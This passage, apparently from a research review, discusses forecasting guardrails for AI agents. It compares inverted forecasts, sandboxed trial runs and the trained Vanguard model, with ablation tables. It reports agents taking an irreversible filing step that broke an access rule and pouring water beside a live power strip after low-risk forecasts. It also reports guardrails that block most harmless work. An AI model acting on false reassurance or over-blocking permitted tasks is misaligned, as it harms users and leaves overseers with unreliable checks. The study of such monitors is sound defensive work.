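When the forecasts were inverted, so that predictions of risk became predictions of safety and vice versa, the guardrail tended to block harmless actions, which are most of what an agent does. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. A high safety score means little if the agent hardly does any work, because an agent that can't open the draft can't publish the names in it.

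In the last test, the guardrail ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. Qwen was no safer with these results than with ordinary forecasts. An agent that knows the immediate result of one action still does not know what later actions will do, and the available safety checks may miss some harms. For Gemini, however, the real results prevented more violations, raising safety from 72.2 to 82.4, and completion rose from 88.2 to 89.7.

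### Forecasts of no risk as reassurance

A wrong forecast can do more harm than no forecast if the agent treats it as permission. In one run recorded by Zhao and colleagues, an agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it, because filing would be irreversible. The forecast put the risk at zero. The agent filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule.

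In another run, an agent also published without further checks after a forecast of zero risk, but the evaluator found no violation. The agent had already verified the claims, so relying on the forecast was reasonable. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often false reassurance leads to harm.

A correct warning can lose its effect when the agent cannot carry out the suggested remedy. In one simulated household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action, and the only remedy it suggested was to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the strip had no working switch, so it proposed pouring again. This time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the guardrail's threshold of 0.7, because pouring was part of the task, even though its forecast mentioned that the strip was still on. The agent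 poured the water and failed the safety check.

Agents can also foresee some risks on their own. One agent working without forecasts switched off an electric fan before cleaning it because it reasoned that liquid could cause a shock. A guardrail adds nothing in such a case, and a carelessly made forecast could even replace the agent's own check.

### Training a model to use its forecasts

Xiong and colleagues provide the best evidence that forecasts can improve safety decisions. They trained one language model, Vanguard, both to forecast how a run will continue and to judge whether it is safe in light of that forecast. During training, a forecast earned a reward for matching the real continuation and for leading to correct judgments:

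reward = (1 − λ) × similarity to what happened + λ × quality of the resulting judgments

The best balance came with λ at 0.5. To find out what the forecasts contributed, Xiong and colleagues compared several versions. The table gives the average share of attacks or other unsafe cases that ended in harm on three benchmarks, and the share of harmless tasks completed on one of them:

| Version | Unsafe outcomes | Harmless tasks completed |
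|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 43.2% | 68.0% |
| Vanguard | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| Vanguard without a forecast when judging | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Trained without forecasting | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Forecasts rewarded only for similarity | 14.5% | 35.1% |
| Forecasting and judging trained separately | 25.4% | 63.9% |
| Vanguard given the real future | 5.2% | 68.0% |

Removing the forecast from the finished model is not a completely fair test, because the model had learned to judge with one. But a version that never learned to forecast did even worse. Giving Vanguard the actual future reduced harm further, so its judgments must depend on what the forecast contains.

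A guardrail trained only to make its forecasts resemble the real future was about as unsafe as one not trained to forecast at all. A forecast can describe many later events correctly and still leave out the one that matters for safety. Training forecasting and judging separately gave the worst safety result of any version, which suggests that adding a forecaster is not enough if the judge hasn't learned to use its forecasts.

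The largest improvement was on LPS-Bench, a set of long computer tasks that test whether agents notice risks while planning. The rate of unsafe outcomes fell from 84.2% without a guardrail to 7.5% with Vanguard, compared with 32.3% for the best other guardrail. These tasks resemble the driver update more than an obviously dangerous command, so the results are stronger evidence for forecasting than SafePred's results on 44 tasks.

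Vanguard still needed much of a run as input before it could predict the harm. When its input covered only the first quarter of the run, 28.0% of cases across the three benchmarks ended in harm, compared with 17.5% when it covered half and 7.2% when it covered everything up to the current step. On LPS-Bench, 49.8% of cases ended in harm when the input covered only the first quarter. Xiong and colleagues explain that evidence of a planning risk often appears only later in the task, so an early forecast may have no evidence to use.
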